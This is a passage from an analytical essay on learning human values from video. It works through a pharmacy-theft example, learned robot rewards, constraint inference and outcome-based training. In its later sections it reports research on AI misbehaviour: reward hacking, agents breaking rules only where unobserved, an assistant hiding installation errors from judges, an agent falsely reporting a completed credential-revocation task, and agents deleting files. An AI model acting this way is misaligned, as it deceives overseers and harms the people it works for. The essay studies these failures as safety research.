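−(1/αT) · Cov( Σₜ ρ_E(sₜ)/ρ(sₜ), Σₜ ∇r(sₜ) ),

where ρ is the learner's own share of time in each state, T is the length of a run, α is the weight on varied behaviour, and the covariance is over the learner's runs. Moving against this gradient raises the reward along runs that pass through states the learner visits too rarely. A state where the expert spends 40% of the time and the learner 10% has a ratio of 4, so it pulls the reward up strongly.

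Given a single run by the expert, this version reached 82% to 94% of the expert's score on four simulated robots. The learned reward also transferred to the four-legged robot with two disabled legs that Fu and colleagues had used, where it scored 141, compared with 130 for Fu's method and 146 for an older one. The experts in these tests were trained programs rather than filmed people.

The formula gives little guidance when the learner's behaviour is far from the expert's. Ni and colleagues therefore mix the expert's runs into the calculation, which biases the result until the learner's behaviour matches the expert's.

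A designer can also write the frequencies by hand, for instance by specifying that the expert never enters certain unsafe states. The experiments with hand-written frequencies covered reaching and exploration but not safety.

### How much time separates two frames

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, use the clock as the training signal. Their model sees two frames, numbers u and v, from an expert's video of T frames, and learns to predict

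d = (v − u)/(T − 1)

The label is positive if the second frame comes later and negative if it comes earlier. Reversed pairs thus serve as examples of lost progress, although the videos show only successes. Training favours pairs of frames close together because the robot's reward at each step is the predicted d between its current frame and the next. In the main experiments, the robot also gets a bonus when it succeeds.

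To justify this, Liu and colleagues assume that the expert loses one point for every step before the goal and takes the shortest route. A frame's value is then the negative of the number of steps left. This simplification is harmless for a robot arm, but applied to people it implies that they only want to finish as soon as possible.

The tests covered ten simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, with 100 videos of each made by scripted programs. After 200,000 steps of practice, the robot succeeded almost every time on nine of them. On nine tasks, it also did better than when it was trained with a reward the simulator's designers wrote by hand. For three tasks, the researchers instead used 20 videos of people and one from the simulator. Either source alone gave low success rates, but the combination did much better.

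The method has trouble with back-and-forth motion. Suppose a hand reaches for a drawer, opens it, puts something in and draws back, and a frame on the way in looks the same as one on the way out. The first is four steps from the goal and the second is one step from it, so the model predicts the average, 2.5, for both. The frame after the first is three steps from the goal, so the predicted distance rises when the hand moves on to it, and the robot can lose reward for doing the right thing. Liu and colleagues suggest also showing the model several earlier frames so it can tell the two moments apart.

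### What order the frames come in

In *Rank-Then-Act*, Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026) use only the order of video frames, not the amount of time between them. They give an image-and-text model the first frame of a clip, followed by the others in shuffled order, and train it to rank the shuffled frames from earliest to latest. Shuffling stops the model from simply ranking frames in the order it sees them.

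The trained model then scores the robot's or game character's own behaviour. Every 15 steps, it ranks shuffled frames from the last 15. The reward is Spearman's rank correlation between these ranks and the true order, averaged over two shuffles. Without ties, for n frames,

reward = 1 − 6 Σ(rank − true position)² / (n(n² − 1))

If the model ranks four frames 1, 2, 4, 3, the squared rank differences sum to 2 and the reward is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The reward ranges from −1 for reversed order to 1 for perfect order.

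The table gives success rates for levels of the Game Boy puzzle Catrap and for the opening of the platform game Kirby. Rank2Reward is an earlier method that learns from frame order.

| Reward | Catrap 2 | Catrap 4 | Catrap 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 100% | 72% | 32% | 7% |
| Rank2Reward | 60% | 20% | 13% | not tested |
| Only for finishing the level | 50% | 7% | 20% | 40% |

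A ranking model trained only on videos of simulated robot arms did as well or better, solving the four levels 100%, 87%, 53% and 13% of the time. One trained on videos of people assembling sofas still solved the second level every time, but the fourth only 7% of the time. Maksyuta and colleagues take this as a sign that the method generalises, which is useful for robotics. It is less encouraging for value learning, because a model that has never seen the puzzle cannot have learned what its players wanted. It must be responding to something more general about how scenes change when a person works on a task.

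The method's failures fit this reading. When the researchers edited film so that the action looped forwards and backwards, one-second windows kept earning reward although nothing was achieved. Windows of three to five seconds mostly corrected this, while very long ones gave almost no signal. On simulated robot tasks, the model occasionally gave high scores to failed runs that looked plausible. A model trained on one Catrap level gave 0.66 to a character on another level who walked into a dead end.

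### Which way objects move

In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson (2026) use real first-person video of people from two large collections, Ego4D and Epic Kitchens. They select clips labelled with a task, such as opening a microwave, and use standard software to track points on the relevant objects. They then train a network to predict where each point will be in the next frame.

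When the robot tries the task, the reward compares the predicted movement of each point, Δp̂, with the observed movement, Δp:

rₜ = Σ max( (Δp̂ · Δp) / (‖Δp̂‖ ‖Δp‖), 0 )

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two movements. A point that moves in the predicted direction contributes 1, one that is 60 degrees off contributes 0.5, and one that moves sideways or backwards contributes 0. Speed doesn't affect the score because the fraction divides by the lengths of the movements, so a door that opens slowly scores as well at each step as one that opens quickly.

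The robot began with ten demonstrations in which a person steered it, then practised for 100 attempts over 60 to 90 minutes. The baseline is VIP, an earlier method that scores each frame by its estimated distance from a picture of the goal.

| Task | Before practice | Object motion | VIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 77% | 23% |
| Fold a cloth | 45% | 73% | 8% |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 57% | 22% |

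The comparison somewhat favours the object-motion reward, because Verghese and Atkeson trained it separately for each task, whereas VIP is one model for many tasks. But two of VIP's mistakes are still informative. In one run with VIP, the robot learned to skip picking up the cloth and hold its hand where it would end up after folding. VIP also gave some reward when the robot missed the microwave's handle and pulled back anyway. The object-motion reward gave none, because the microwave had not moved.

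With this reward, the robot kept handling the objects instead of finishing the task, because finishing ended the attempt and with it the reward. Verghese and Atkeson therefore scaled the reward to lie between 0 and 1 and then subtracted 1, so that each extra step lowers the total reward unless the objects move exactly as predicted.

### The four rewards in the pharmacy

Adding times to the pharmacy film shows what these rewards respond to. Suppose an honest customer spends 10 seconds at the shelf, 180 out of view while queueing and paying, and 10 at the door. A thief spends the same time at the shelf and the door but only 20 seconds out of view. The camera records the same three scenes for both. All four rewards are learned only from video of honest customers.

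State frequencies do differ between the honest customer, who is out of view for 90% of the visit, and the thief, who is out of view for 50%. But a robot can match the honest customer's 90% by standing behind a display for three minutes and then leaving with the medicine.

With the time between frames, the robot earns a reward when the scene changes from shelf to empty shop, and a similar one when it changes from empty shop to door. Call each of them x. The empty frames in between look identical and earn nothing. Liu and colleagues discount later rewards by 0.99 per step, and with one step per second the honest visit is worth

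x + 0.99¹⁸⁰x ≈ 1.16x

while the theft is worth x + 0.99²⁰x ≈ 1.82x. So a reward learned entirely from people who paid would favour stealing, because stealing is quicker.

A reward learned from frame order is almost the same for the two visits. The shelf comes before the door in both, and nobody can rank identical frames of an empty shop, so the average reward for the wait is about zero.

A reward based on object motion also scores the medicine's movement the same in both cases, since the box goes from the shelf to the door whether the customer buys it or the thief steals it. But Verghese and Atkeson subtract 1 from the reward, so each second in which no tracked object moves as predicted scores −1. The honest customer would therefore lose 160 more points than the thief because of the time spent queueing.

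A second camera at the till would help some of these methods more than others:

| Reward based on | Responds to | Largely ignores | Could favour paying if |
|---|---|---|---|
| State frequencies | Time spent in each state | The order of states | The state records the payment |
| Time between frames | How late in the task a frame looks, and how soon the robot gets there | Steps the robot skips | Payment leaves a trace that is still visible at the end |
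| Frame order | Whether recent frames run in a familiar order | Speed, and how far the task has advanced | Leaving without paying looks out of order |
| Object motion | The direction in which chosen objects move | The objects' speed and the person's own movements | The money is one of the chosen objects |

The predicted distances in the second row, if they are consistent, add up along any path to the distance between its first and last frames. Going from the shelf to the door by way of the till therefore earns the same total reward as going straight there. Film of the customer paying would not make the robot stop at the till unless something such as a receipt was still visible in the last frame.

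The rewards based on time and frame order use whole images, so they can respond to the position of a hand or a robot arm as well as to the objects. Verghese and Atkeson deliberately exclude hand and arm position because they want the robot to match the outcomes of what people do, not the actions. This is why their robot got no reward at the microwave for movements that didn't produce the outcome. It also means that someone has to decide which objects count, and a person who lists the medicine but not the money has already decided part of what the robot was supposed to learn.

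### Whether the actions are recorded, inferred or skipped

Larger projects deal with the missing actions in several ways, including training without them, as with the 15,000 hours of human video without action labels mentioned earlier. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, describes V-PTR, which learns from human video to estimate how well things are going before it learns robot control. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier system, DVD, which learns to tell whether two videos show the same task. A robot can then earn reward when video of its behaviour matches video of a person.

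Other developers infer the actions with an inverse dynamics model, as in the Minecraft and computer-use projects mentioned earlier, or replace them with latent actions. *Learning Skills from Action-Free Videos* (Fang, Hung and colleagues, 2025) uses optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames. Its simulated tests used 50 videos without actions for each task, and 10 recordings with actions to train a small model that turns flow into robot commands.

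Methods that don't use the person's actions still tend to need the robot's. Verghese and Atkeson use ten demonstrations with every command recorded, and a robot that practises always has a log of its own commands. These recordings show how a robot can produce a result, but not which of several ways the person in the video chose.

Much of the data for recent reward models comes from robots. Liang and colleagues describe a collection of more than a million runs, including failures, from 21 kinds of robot. A model can learn from these runs what success and failure look like, but whoever set the tasks chose the goals.

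### What "preference" and "value" mean here

The vocabulary of these papers can make them sound closer to value learning than they are. Verghese and Atkeson use "human preferences" to mean the predicted movement of objects from one frame to the next, such as how a cloth usually moves when people fold it. A person who loves folding and one who does it for a wage would have the same "preferences" in this sense.

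Value normally means the expected total reward. In *TimeRewarder* and VIP, it is essentially the time left before the goal, so a pause lowers the apparent value of everything before it. If a parent stops halfway through cooking to comfort a child, the earlier cooking steps look less useful.

Ni and colleagues come closer to the ordinary meaning when they write that their method can encode preferences for "how tasks are performed". One of their tests goes slightly beyond success by measuring how closely a robot arm's positions match a chosen distribution. The other tests of the four methods measure task scores, success rates, or how well the reward tracks progress. No test measures whether people would object to the way the robot did the job.

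### Tests of more than success

A common test of a progress score is whether it rises from frame to frame in a successful video. *TimeRewarder* did better on this test than both baselines. But Liang and colleagues point out that any score that rises with time will pass, even if it is unrelated to the task.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, used human judgement instead. They took pairs of real robot runs that people had rated and measured how often three reward models ranked each pair the same way. The rankings matched 72% to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, and 52% to 62% of the time for using tools. Guessing would match 50% of the time.

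One task was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot hit the bowl, and all three models still gave high rewards. The instruction mentioned the bowl and the collision was clearly visible, so neither a missing action nor an unstated preference can explain the mistake. Tian and colleagues blame training data that consist almost entirely of successes. Written descriptions of failures hardly helped, but videos of failures raised one model's accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Its accuracy on harder tasks rose by about 10%, but only when the examples also marked how bad each moment was.

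They also consider the objection that the models get too little information, since video lacks force, touch and sound. They answer that people judge the same behaviour well without those signals. This is convincing for the bowl, but less so for the rated runs, because the people who rated them had run the trials themselves and could inspect the robot's logged actions.

These results show that a progress score can miss a harm even when the harm appears in the video. They do not measure what is lost by learning from video of people, because these models were trained mainly on robot recordings and general image and text data.

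Newer methods try to make the score follow the task more closely. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) notes that labels based on time force progress to rise throughout a demonstration, even when some movements achieve nothing. The score in *Event2Reward* (2026) can stay level when a robot stalls and fall when it undoes something. It would therefore reflect that the robot had dropped a box, but not that the box was stolen.

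Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best models ranked whole runs well enough to help select or filter them, but their moment-by-moment scores tracked how much of the run had elapsed more closely than the actual state of the task. Some of the videos also had versions that left out the view needed to judge the result. No model signalled that this view was missing, though a person watching could have noticed.

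## Whether outcome-only learning permits harmful means

A reward that ignores how people got a result does no harm until a machine acts on it. The worry that the machine will then act badly rests on four premises:

1. The record does not distinguish harmful means from harmless ones.
2. The learned reward therefore scores them alike.
3. The system maximises that reward instead of staying close to what people do.
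4. A harmful means is available, and it costs the system less.

If all four are true, the system will use the harmful means. But each can be false, and designers can influence all of them.

### The price of using the till

Suppose the pharmacy robot scores 10 for bringing the medicine and loses 0.5 for the time and battery power it uses at the till. It then scores 9.5 if it pays and 10 if it takes the medicine without paying. The value of the medicine doesn't affect this 0.5 gap, because the robot gets the medicine either way.

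A learner with a full log of the customers' actions would have inferred a preference of 3.89 for paying. Adding that preference makes paying worth 13.39, which is 3.39 more than taking without paying. The estimate could be far less accurate and still work, because any preference above 0.5 is enough. In the earlier choice model, that means customers who pay more than 62% of the time. But a preference of 3.89 doesn't rule out taking without paying, which is again the better option, by 1.11, on a day when a long queue raises the penalty for using the till to 5.

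| If this premise is false | What follows |
|---|---|
| The record hides the means | The learner has some evidence about paying and may learn to prefer it |
| The reward scores the means alike | Paying wins if the reward favours it by more than 0.5; a reward that favours speed makes theft more attractive still |
| The system maximises the reward | The robot steals about as often as whatever it copies |
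| The harmful means is available and cheaper | The robot pays, but only until stealing becomes possible and cheaper |

### Harms that leave traces

Many harms are visible afterwards. After a theft, for example, money is missing from the till at closing time, or the shopkeeper is upset. Film from elsewhere shows people apologising to someone who is upset, or comforting them, so a learner that never sees a theft could still discover that people dislike causing distress.

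Suppose the robot's reward drops by 20 whenever the shopkeeper visibly notices a theft. If the shopkeeper notices one theft in ten, the expected penalty is 2, and paying has an expected reward 1.5 higher than taking. If the shopkeeper notices one in a hundred, the expected penalty is 0.2, and taking has an expected reward 0.3 higher than paying. The robot can also improve its score by waiting to steal until the shopkeeper's back is turned.

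*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that this problem is general, because training penalises only the violations that something detects. It penalises neither a system that always follows a rule nor one that follows it only where a violation would be noticed, and the training records can't be used to tell them apart. When breaking the rule helps with the task, training favours the second system. So visible traces do weaken the argument, but they protect the shopkeeper only where the robot expects them to appear.

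### What the learner already expects

A learner can treat paying and taking differently even if the film doesn't distinguish them, by assuming from the start that people use ordinary means. Suppose it gives some probability to customers preferring to pay by 3.89, and the rest to their having no preference. A robot that maximises the expected score will pay if the first probability is above 0.5/3.89, or about 13%. If the rest goes instead to customers preferring to steal by 3.89, the threshold rises to about 56%.

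This is probably the weakest point in the argument, because a model trained on a large amount of text will have learned what shops are and that people object to theft. However, the film can't correct such assumptions where they are wrong. They also help least with means that no person has used, such as a robot cancelling its card payment after leaving the shop.

An agent can also know a norm and still break it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave language-model agents performance targets that conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. Some agents broke the rules because they found no permitted way to meet the target, and afterwards correctly identified their own actions as unethical. The paper recommends training agents to treat such rules as limits on which plans they may consider, not as penalties to weigh against the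 task. The pharmacy robot would then exclude theft from its options, however long the queue.

### Staying close to what people do

A robot that copied the customers' recorded choices would steal 2% of the time, whatever the till cost. Many systems mix copying with maximising. They maximise the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy π₀. The best policy for this objective has

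π(take)/π(pay) = π₀(take)/π₀(pay) × exp(0.5/β)

If the reference policy steals 2% of the time, the robot steals about 3.3% of the time when β is 1 and about 75% of the time when β is 0.1. When the penalty is weak, a small saving can therefore lead the robot to steal often even if the reference policy rarely does.

The designers can't get the reference policy from the film either, because the film is consistent with any rate of theft. If they assume an even split between paying and stealing, the robot steals 62% of the time when β is 1. Imitation protects the shopkeeper only if the record shows the means, or if the reference policy comes from something that already pays.

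*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how this kind of optimisation changes a robot's mistakes. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a reward model called Robometer scored its attempts from camera images and the written instruction. For comparison, the researchers also trained the robot on the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task. The first two rows are from simulation, and the last is from a physical robot arm.

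| Measure | Before training | Trained on Robometer | Trained on true completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the middle drawer | 17% | 27% | 31% |
| Opened the wrong drawer instead | 14% | 25% | 16% |
| Opened the wrong drawer instead, physical robot | 8% | 24% | 10% |

Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most attempts achieved little. Under gentle optimisation, a type of result becomes more common if it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace. Opening the right drawer and opening the wrong one both scored above that average, so both became more common. A designer who checked only the success rate would have seen it rise and missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures. Optimising more gently slowed that increase but did not prevent it.

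The same thing could happen in the pharmacy. If most of the robot's early attempts end without medicine, paying for the medicine and stealing it both score well above average, so training on deliveries makes both more common.

The comparison is limited because Robometer misjudged the wrong drawer even though it was plainly visible in the images, whereas in the pharmacy, interpreting the film better would not help. The experiment shows what optimisation does when a reward scores two results nearly alike, but not that learning from film of people produces such a reward.

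Luo and colleagues also found a repair. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the images again and scored the new ones. Wrong-drawer failures then stayed about as rare as under the true completion signal. In the pharmacy this repair would backfire. The instruction names the medicine but not the money, so the repair would put the money back and erase the visible difference between paying and stealing.

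Some visual rewards don't reliably measure even the result. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a system trained on an image-and-text model's judgements earned increasing predicted reward but never completed its task. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a model that gave the highest score to a robot holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it on the towel. These failures concern the goal rather than the means, so they add little to the case about theft.

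### Shortcuts that people avoid

The options people pass up can be evidence of what they think is wrong. In the timed version of the pharmacy film, honest customers were out of view for 180 seconds and thieves for only 20. If the honest customers disliked waiting and could have walked straight out, they must have had some reason to stay. Constraint inference is a method for finding rules that would explain why people didn't take a better-scoring option.

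Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner already knows people's ordinary reward, the transition function and the available options. Under a set of bans C, the probability of a permitted path ξ is

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C),

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted paths. Banning a popular path makes Z(C) smaller, which makes the paths that people did take more probable. The algorithm works as follows:

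1. It calculates how often people would take each path if there were no extra rules.
2. For each state, action or other feature that a rule might ban, it adds up the probability of the paths that the ban would remove.
3. It rejects any ban that somebody in the record broke.
4. It adopts the ban that removes the most probability, then repeats the process until another ban would hardly improve the fit.

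The last step matters because the bans that fit best would forbid everything people were not seen doing.

Suppose a customer loses 1 point for each minute of waiting. Walking out saves 160 seconds, or about 2.7 points, so without a rule against stealing only about 6.5% of customers would wait. Each customer who waits multiplies the odds in favour of such a rule by about 15, and three multiply them by more than 3,000. This is the best reply to the claim that the record hides the means, because footage can provide evidence about stealing even if it never shows the till.

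The reply depends on knowing which options were open. If a turnstile by the till opens only after payment, customers will wait whatever they think of theft, so their waiting is not evidence that they follow a rule against it. A learner that doesn't know about the turnstile will infer an objection to theft that the customers may not have. If it wrongly believes there is a turnstile, it will miss a real objection, and a robot able to walk out without paying would have no reason not to do so. Customers may also wait for another reason, such as a pharmacist taking three minutes to prepare each prescription.

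Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers walking across a floor. They first learned the ordinary reward from people crossing the empty floor. The algorithm then correctly inferred from walks around an obstacle that something was in the middle, though it also marked three free squares as blocked. Film of the walks would have been enough here, because each step shows which way the person chose to go.

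In a simulated grid, the algorithm missed a real ban on one diagonal move because the move led away from the goal, so nobody would have made it even if it were allowed. This is a serious gap for machines whose easiest options differ from ours. People rarely enter a pharmacy through the roof, but the method wouldn't infer a rule from that, and the roof might be a convenient way in for a drone.

A single violation can also make the method fail, because the method rejects any ban that somebody broke. If 2% of customers steal, a record of 100 customers has an 87% chance of including at least one thief.

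A newer method creates its own examples of forbidden behaviour. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, start from an expert's recorded states and actions:

1. They train a model to predict the next state from the present state and action.
2. They make small random changes to a few of the expert's successive actions and predict where these would have led.
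3. If the altered version would have scored higher than the expert's own, they treat it as probably forbidden.
4. They train a network to mark such behaviour as forbidden and the expert's as allowed.

The third step assumes that the expert found the best permitted behaviour, so anything better must break a rule. In four simulated mazes, the inferred and true forbidden regions overlapped by 0.71 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method, which also needed recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour, averaged 0.43. On five simulated robots, the new method led to 35% to 97% fewer violations than the earlier one.

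Film of people would satisfy few of the method's assumptions. It contains no recorded actions to alter, and people are often far from finding the best option. The main experiments also take the reward as known, whereas value learning has to find it. A customer who enjoys chatting to the pharmacist will wait even if there is no rule.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a rule can be hard to tell from a preference. Under fairly mild conditions, a person with a limit on their average number of violations behaves exactly like a person with no limit who incurs a suitable penalty for each one. The two may act differently when circumstances change. A person who follows a strict rule against stealing still pays when they dislike the queue by 5, but someone who dislikes stealing by 3.89 might not.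 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a learned reward is sure to work under new transition functions and new constraints only if it matches the true one up to a constant.

An inferred rule may also fit only the people whose behaviour it was inferred from. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) considers a driver steering through a forest. To avoid hitting trees, a careful driver avoids every position and speed from which a crash is inevitable. Constraint inference finds this whole set of states, not just the trees, and the size of the set depends on the vehicle. If the driver's car can stop in 20 metres, the method will treat being 30 metres from a tree as safe, although a lorry that needs 40 metres would hit it.

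### Right answers by wrong reasoning

Developers often train language models with outcome-based feedback, which rewards only a correct final answer. Process-based feedback also evaluates each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two on school mathematics. A model trained on final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and one trained on worked solutions got 22.3% wrong. But 19.8% of the first model's correct answers came with a mistake in the reasoning, compared with 11.4% of the second's. These reasoning-error figures are rough because the human raters disagreed a good deal. In one example, the model correctly calculated how many face masks somebody used, but wrote that the person "goes out 6 face masks every day".

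Another result is more encouraging for learning from outcomes. Uesato and colleagues trained a separate model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be correct. Its predictions matched the labels it was trained on 77% of the time, but matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time. It had apparently learned to check the reasoning because that was easier than working out the answer. Using this model to guide training reduced the share of correct answers that contained reasoning mistakes to between 3% and 6%.

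A system that learns only from outcomes can therefore learn a good process when that process is the easiest way to the outcome. Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a wrong step normally makes the answer wrong. In other settings, bad behaviour can help achieve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied. The pharmacy example is another case, since skipping the till makes the delivery easier.

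Recent work finds the same gap in newer models. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, point out that a reward for final answers gives full marks to flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that a model trained this way scored much lower on competition problems when its reasoning also had to be sound. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of a model that answered a chart question correctly but invented the visual evidence for its answer.

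In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small model used its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short at different points and checking whether the answer changed. After the model was trained on final answers, its answers depended less on its reasoning in 19 of 40 tasks. In 17 tasks, it also became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning. Adding rewards for reasoning that affected the answer and that let another model work it out corrected both problems without lowering accuracy.

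These experiments support the claim that rewarding results alone leaves the steps poorly controlled, but they apply only partly to learning from people. The models got their reward from an answer key rather than from watching people, and bad reasoning in arithmetic doesn't harm anyone. The researchers could also read every step, whereas film of people leaves some steps out.

### Penalising the machine's own steps

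Designers can usually record what their own machine does, even if nobody recorded what people did. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) uses such records to train agents that act on someone's behalf. A simple program checks each action against fixed rules, such as not repeating a request that somebody has just refused. The agent receives a reward for completing the task and a penalty for each violation.

On simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks, agents trained only on results broke the rules in nearly every attempt. On a benchmark where agents type commands into a real computer system, those trained only on results averaged 3.71 harmful actions per attempt, such as deleting files, compared with 0.66 for agents that also had the penalty. Success rates were similar, at 12% and 10%, but so low that they are weak evidence about whether safety reduces performance. Agents trained with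 the penalty but no reward for results failed completely, because the safest policy was to do nothing.

Of these experiments, Li and Shi's bears most directly on whether harmful means are easier, since breaking a rule often speeds up the task. But a person wrote the rules, and the open question in value learning is where such rules come from. Once a shopkeeper has told the designers that customers must pay, a program can check the robot's log for a payment without knowing what any customer did.

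Many rules are too vague for a simple program to check. Designers can instead train another model to judge each step, but *VeriGate* (2026) notes that such models can be biased and that systems can learn to exploit them. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that these models may reward fluent but incorrect reasoning. Rewards for final results are harder to exploit when the checker is trustworthy.

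Designers can also intervene after training. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) studies agents that were trained to score points in games and commit violations such as stealing and trespassing as they play. Classifiers that recognise such behaviour steer the agents' choices during play, and giving the classifiers more weight reduces the number of violations.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

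Designers can train a machine on people's preferences between examples of its behaviour instead of writing rules. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the people judging the behaviour don't see everything. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages when an installation fails. It learns to hide them if the judges are trusting enough.

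Suppose a judge rates the pharmacy robot from the shop camera and believes there is a 90% chance that it paid. Using the earlier scores of 13.39 for paying and 10 for taking, the judge values every delivery at

0.9 × 13.39 + 0.1 × 10 ≈ 13.05

These ratings are 3.05 too high for a theft and 0.34 too low for a purchase. Training on them gives the robot no reason to pay, and even a slight preference for quick deliveries would make theft look better than buying.

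Lang and colleagues call this kind of failure deceptive inflation. Compared with the truly best policy, the machine looks better to the judges and they overestimate it more. In the opposite failure, overjustification, the machine gives up too much value to correct the judges' doubts. Suppose the judges think there is only a 20% chance that the robot paid, and so value an ordinary delivery at 10.68. If the robot proves that it paid by holding a receipt up to the camera, which lowers the delivery's value by 1, they value that delivery at 12.39. The robot will show its receipt every time, although paying without showing it would be worth 13.39. This loss is much smaller than the loss from theft.

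A policy that looks best to the judges but is not truly best provably shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, under two conditions. The state of the world must determine what the judges see, with no randomness, and a truly best policy must not look best to them.

A learner can try to allow for what the judge can't see, but some ambiguity can remain even if it models the judge's beliefs exactly. If the trusting judge never sees a receipt, the learner can infer only the average value, 13.05, from the ratings. That average fits paying being worth 13.39 and taking 10, but it also fits both being worth 13.05. In four small tests, a learner that modelled the judge's beliefs found the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The usual method never found it.

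*DecepEval* (2026) describes the same danger in agents that report on their own work. One agent, given an incentive to finish, reported that it had completed a procedure for revoking credentials when it had not. Readers who saw only the report would have believed it, but the record of the agent's steps showed that it was false. A judge who doubts the pharmacy robot can likewise check its log for the payment, but no such log exists for the customers on film.

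## What stays uncertain when actions are recorded

With a log of every choice its customers ever made, the pharmacy would still be uncertain about much of what they value. Even if people planned perfectly, several reward functions would fit the same choices. People also forget, procrastinate and misjudge, so a learner has to work out how they do this as well as what they want.

### One policy, many possible wants

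In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The learner already knows the whole policy π and looks for pairs that satisfy p(R) = π.

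Any reward function at all belongs to such a pair, because the planner could be one that returns π whatever the reward. Three of the pairs that fit are especially simple:

1. The person wants nothing, and the planner returns π regardless.
2. The reward is 1 for the action that π picks and 0 for every other action. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
3. The reward is −1 for the action that π picks and 0 for every other action. The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

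A customer who always pays might do so out of habit, might want to pay for its own sake, or might hate paying and always do what they like least. All three explanations predict every payment correctly.

A sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits equally well. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

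Customers who want to pay and are good at getting what they want behave the same way as customers who want to steal and are equally good at getting the opposite of what they want. In the earlier choice model, switching from the first description to the second means changing the entropy weight λ from 1 to −1. When 98% of customers pay, this changes the inferred preference from 3.89 for paying to 3.89 for stealing.

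Watching people in more environments cannot show which pair of planner and reward function is correct, because both pairs predict the same behaviour everywhere. The possible harm is also large. If a robot knows nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the observed behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

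When several theories fit the same evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to a program that produces a fitting pair makes it produce π. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. The three simple pairs are only slightly more complex than π.

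They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer. For example, the last digits of someone's social security number can affect how much they will pay for goods, and a reasonable planner would have to include the reason this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this step as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument, because the reasonable explanation may be long and still be the shortest way to produce human behaviour, which is also complicated.

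A value learner has to identify which part of its description is the reward, because the robot will maximise that part. A physicist who only wants predictions has no such requirement and can use any description that predicts correctly. This difference answers the objection that the same argument would undermine physics, since a "law" that merely lists every event fits all observations.

Neither reply deals with the opposed pair. A program that picks the lowest-scoring action is as short as one that picks the highest, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer one over the other.

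Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the opposed pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, and argue that a learner cannot get it from observation alone. They think people share many such assumptions, which would explain why we often agree about what others want. But ruling out a few bad pairs leaves many similar ones. For example, a learner could still conclude that a customer wants nothing on weekdays but everything they do at weekends.

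In their poker example, Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect him to win because he seems confident. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help, but only if we assume that she then acts on what she wants.

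### Small errors about how people choose

Most methods avoid this problem by choosing a planner in advance, such as the choice model used for the commuter. That planner will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how wrong this can make the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions. This distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are almost unrelated.

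One of their theorems is that if the learner's assumed discount rate differs at all from the person's, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. This holds for all the standard models of choice, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

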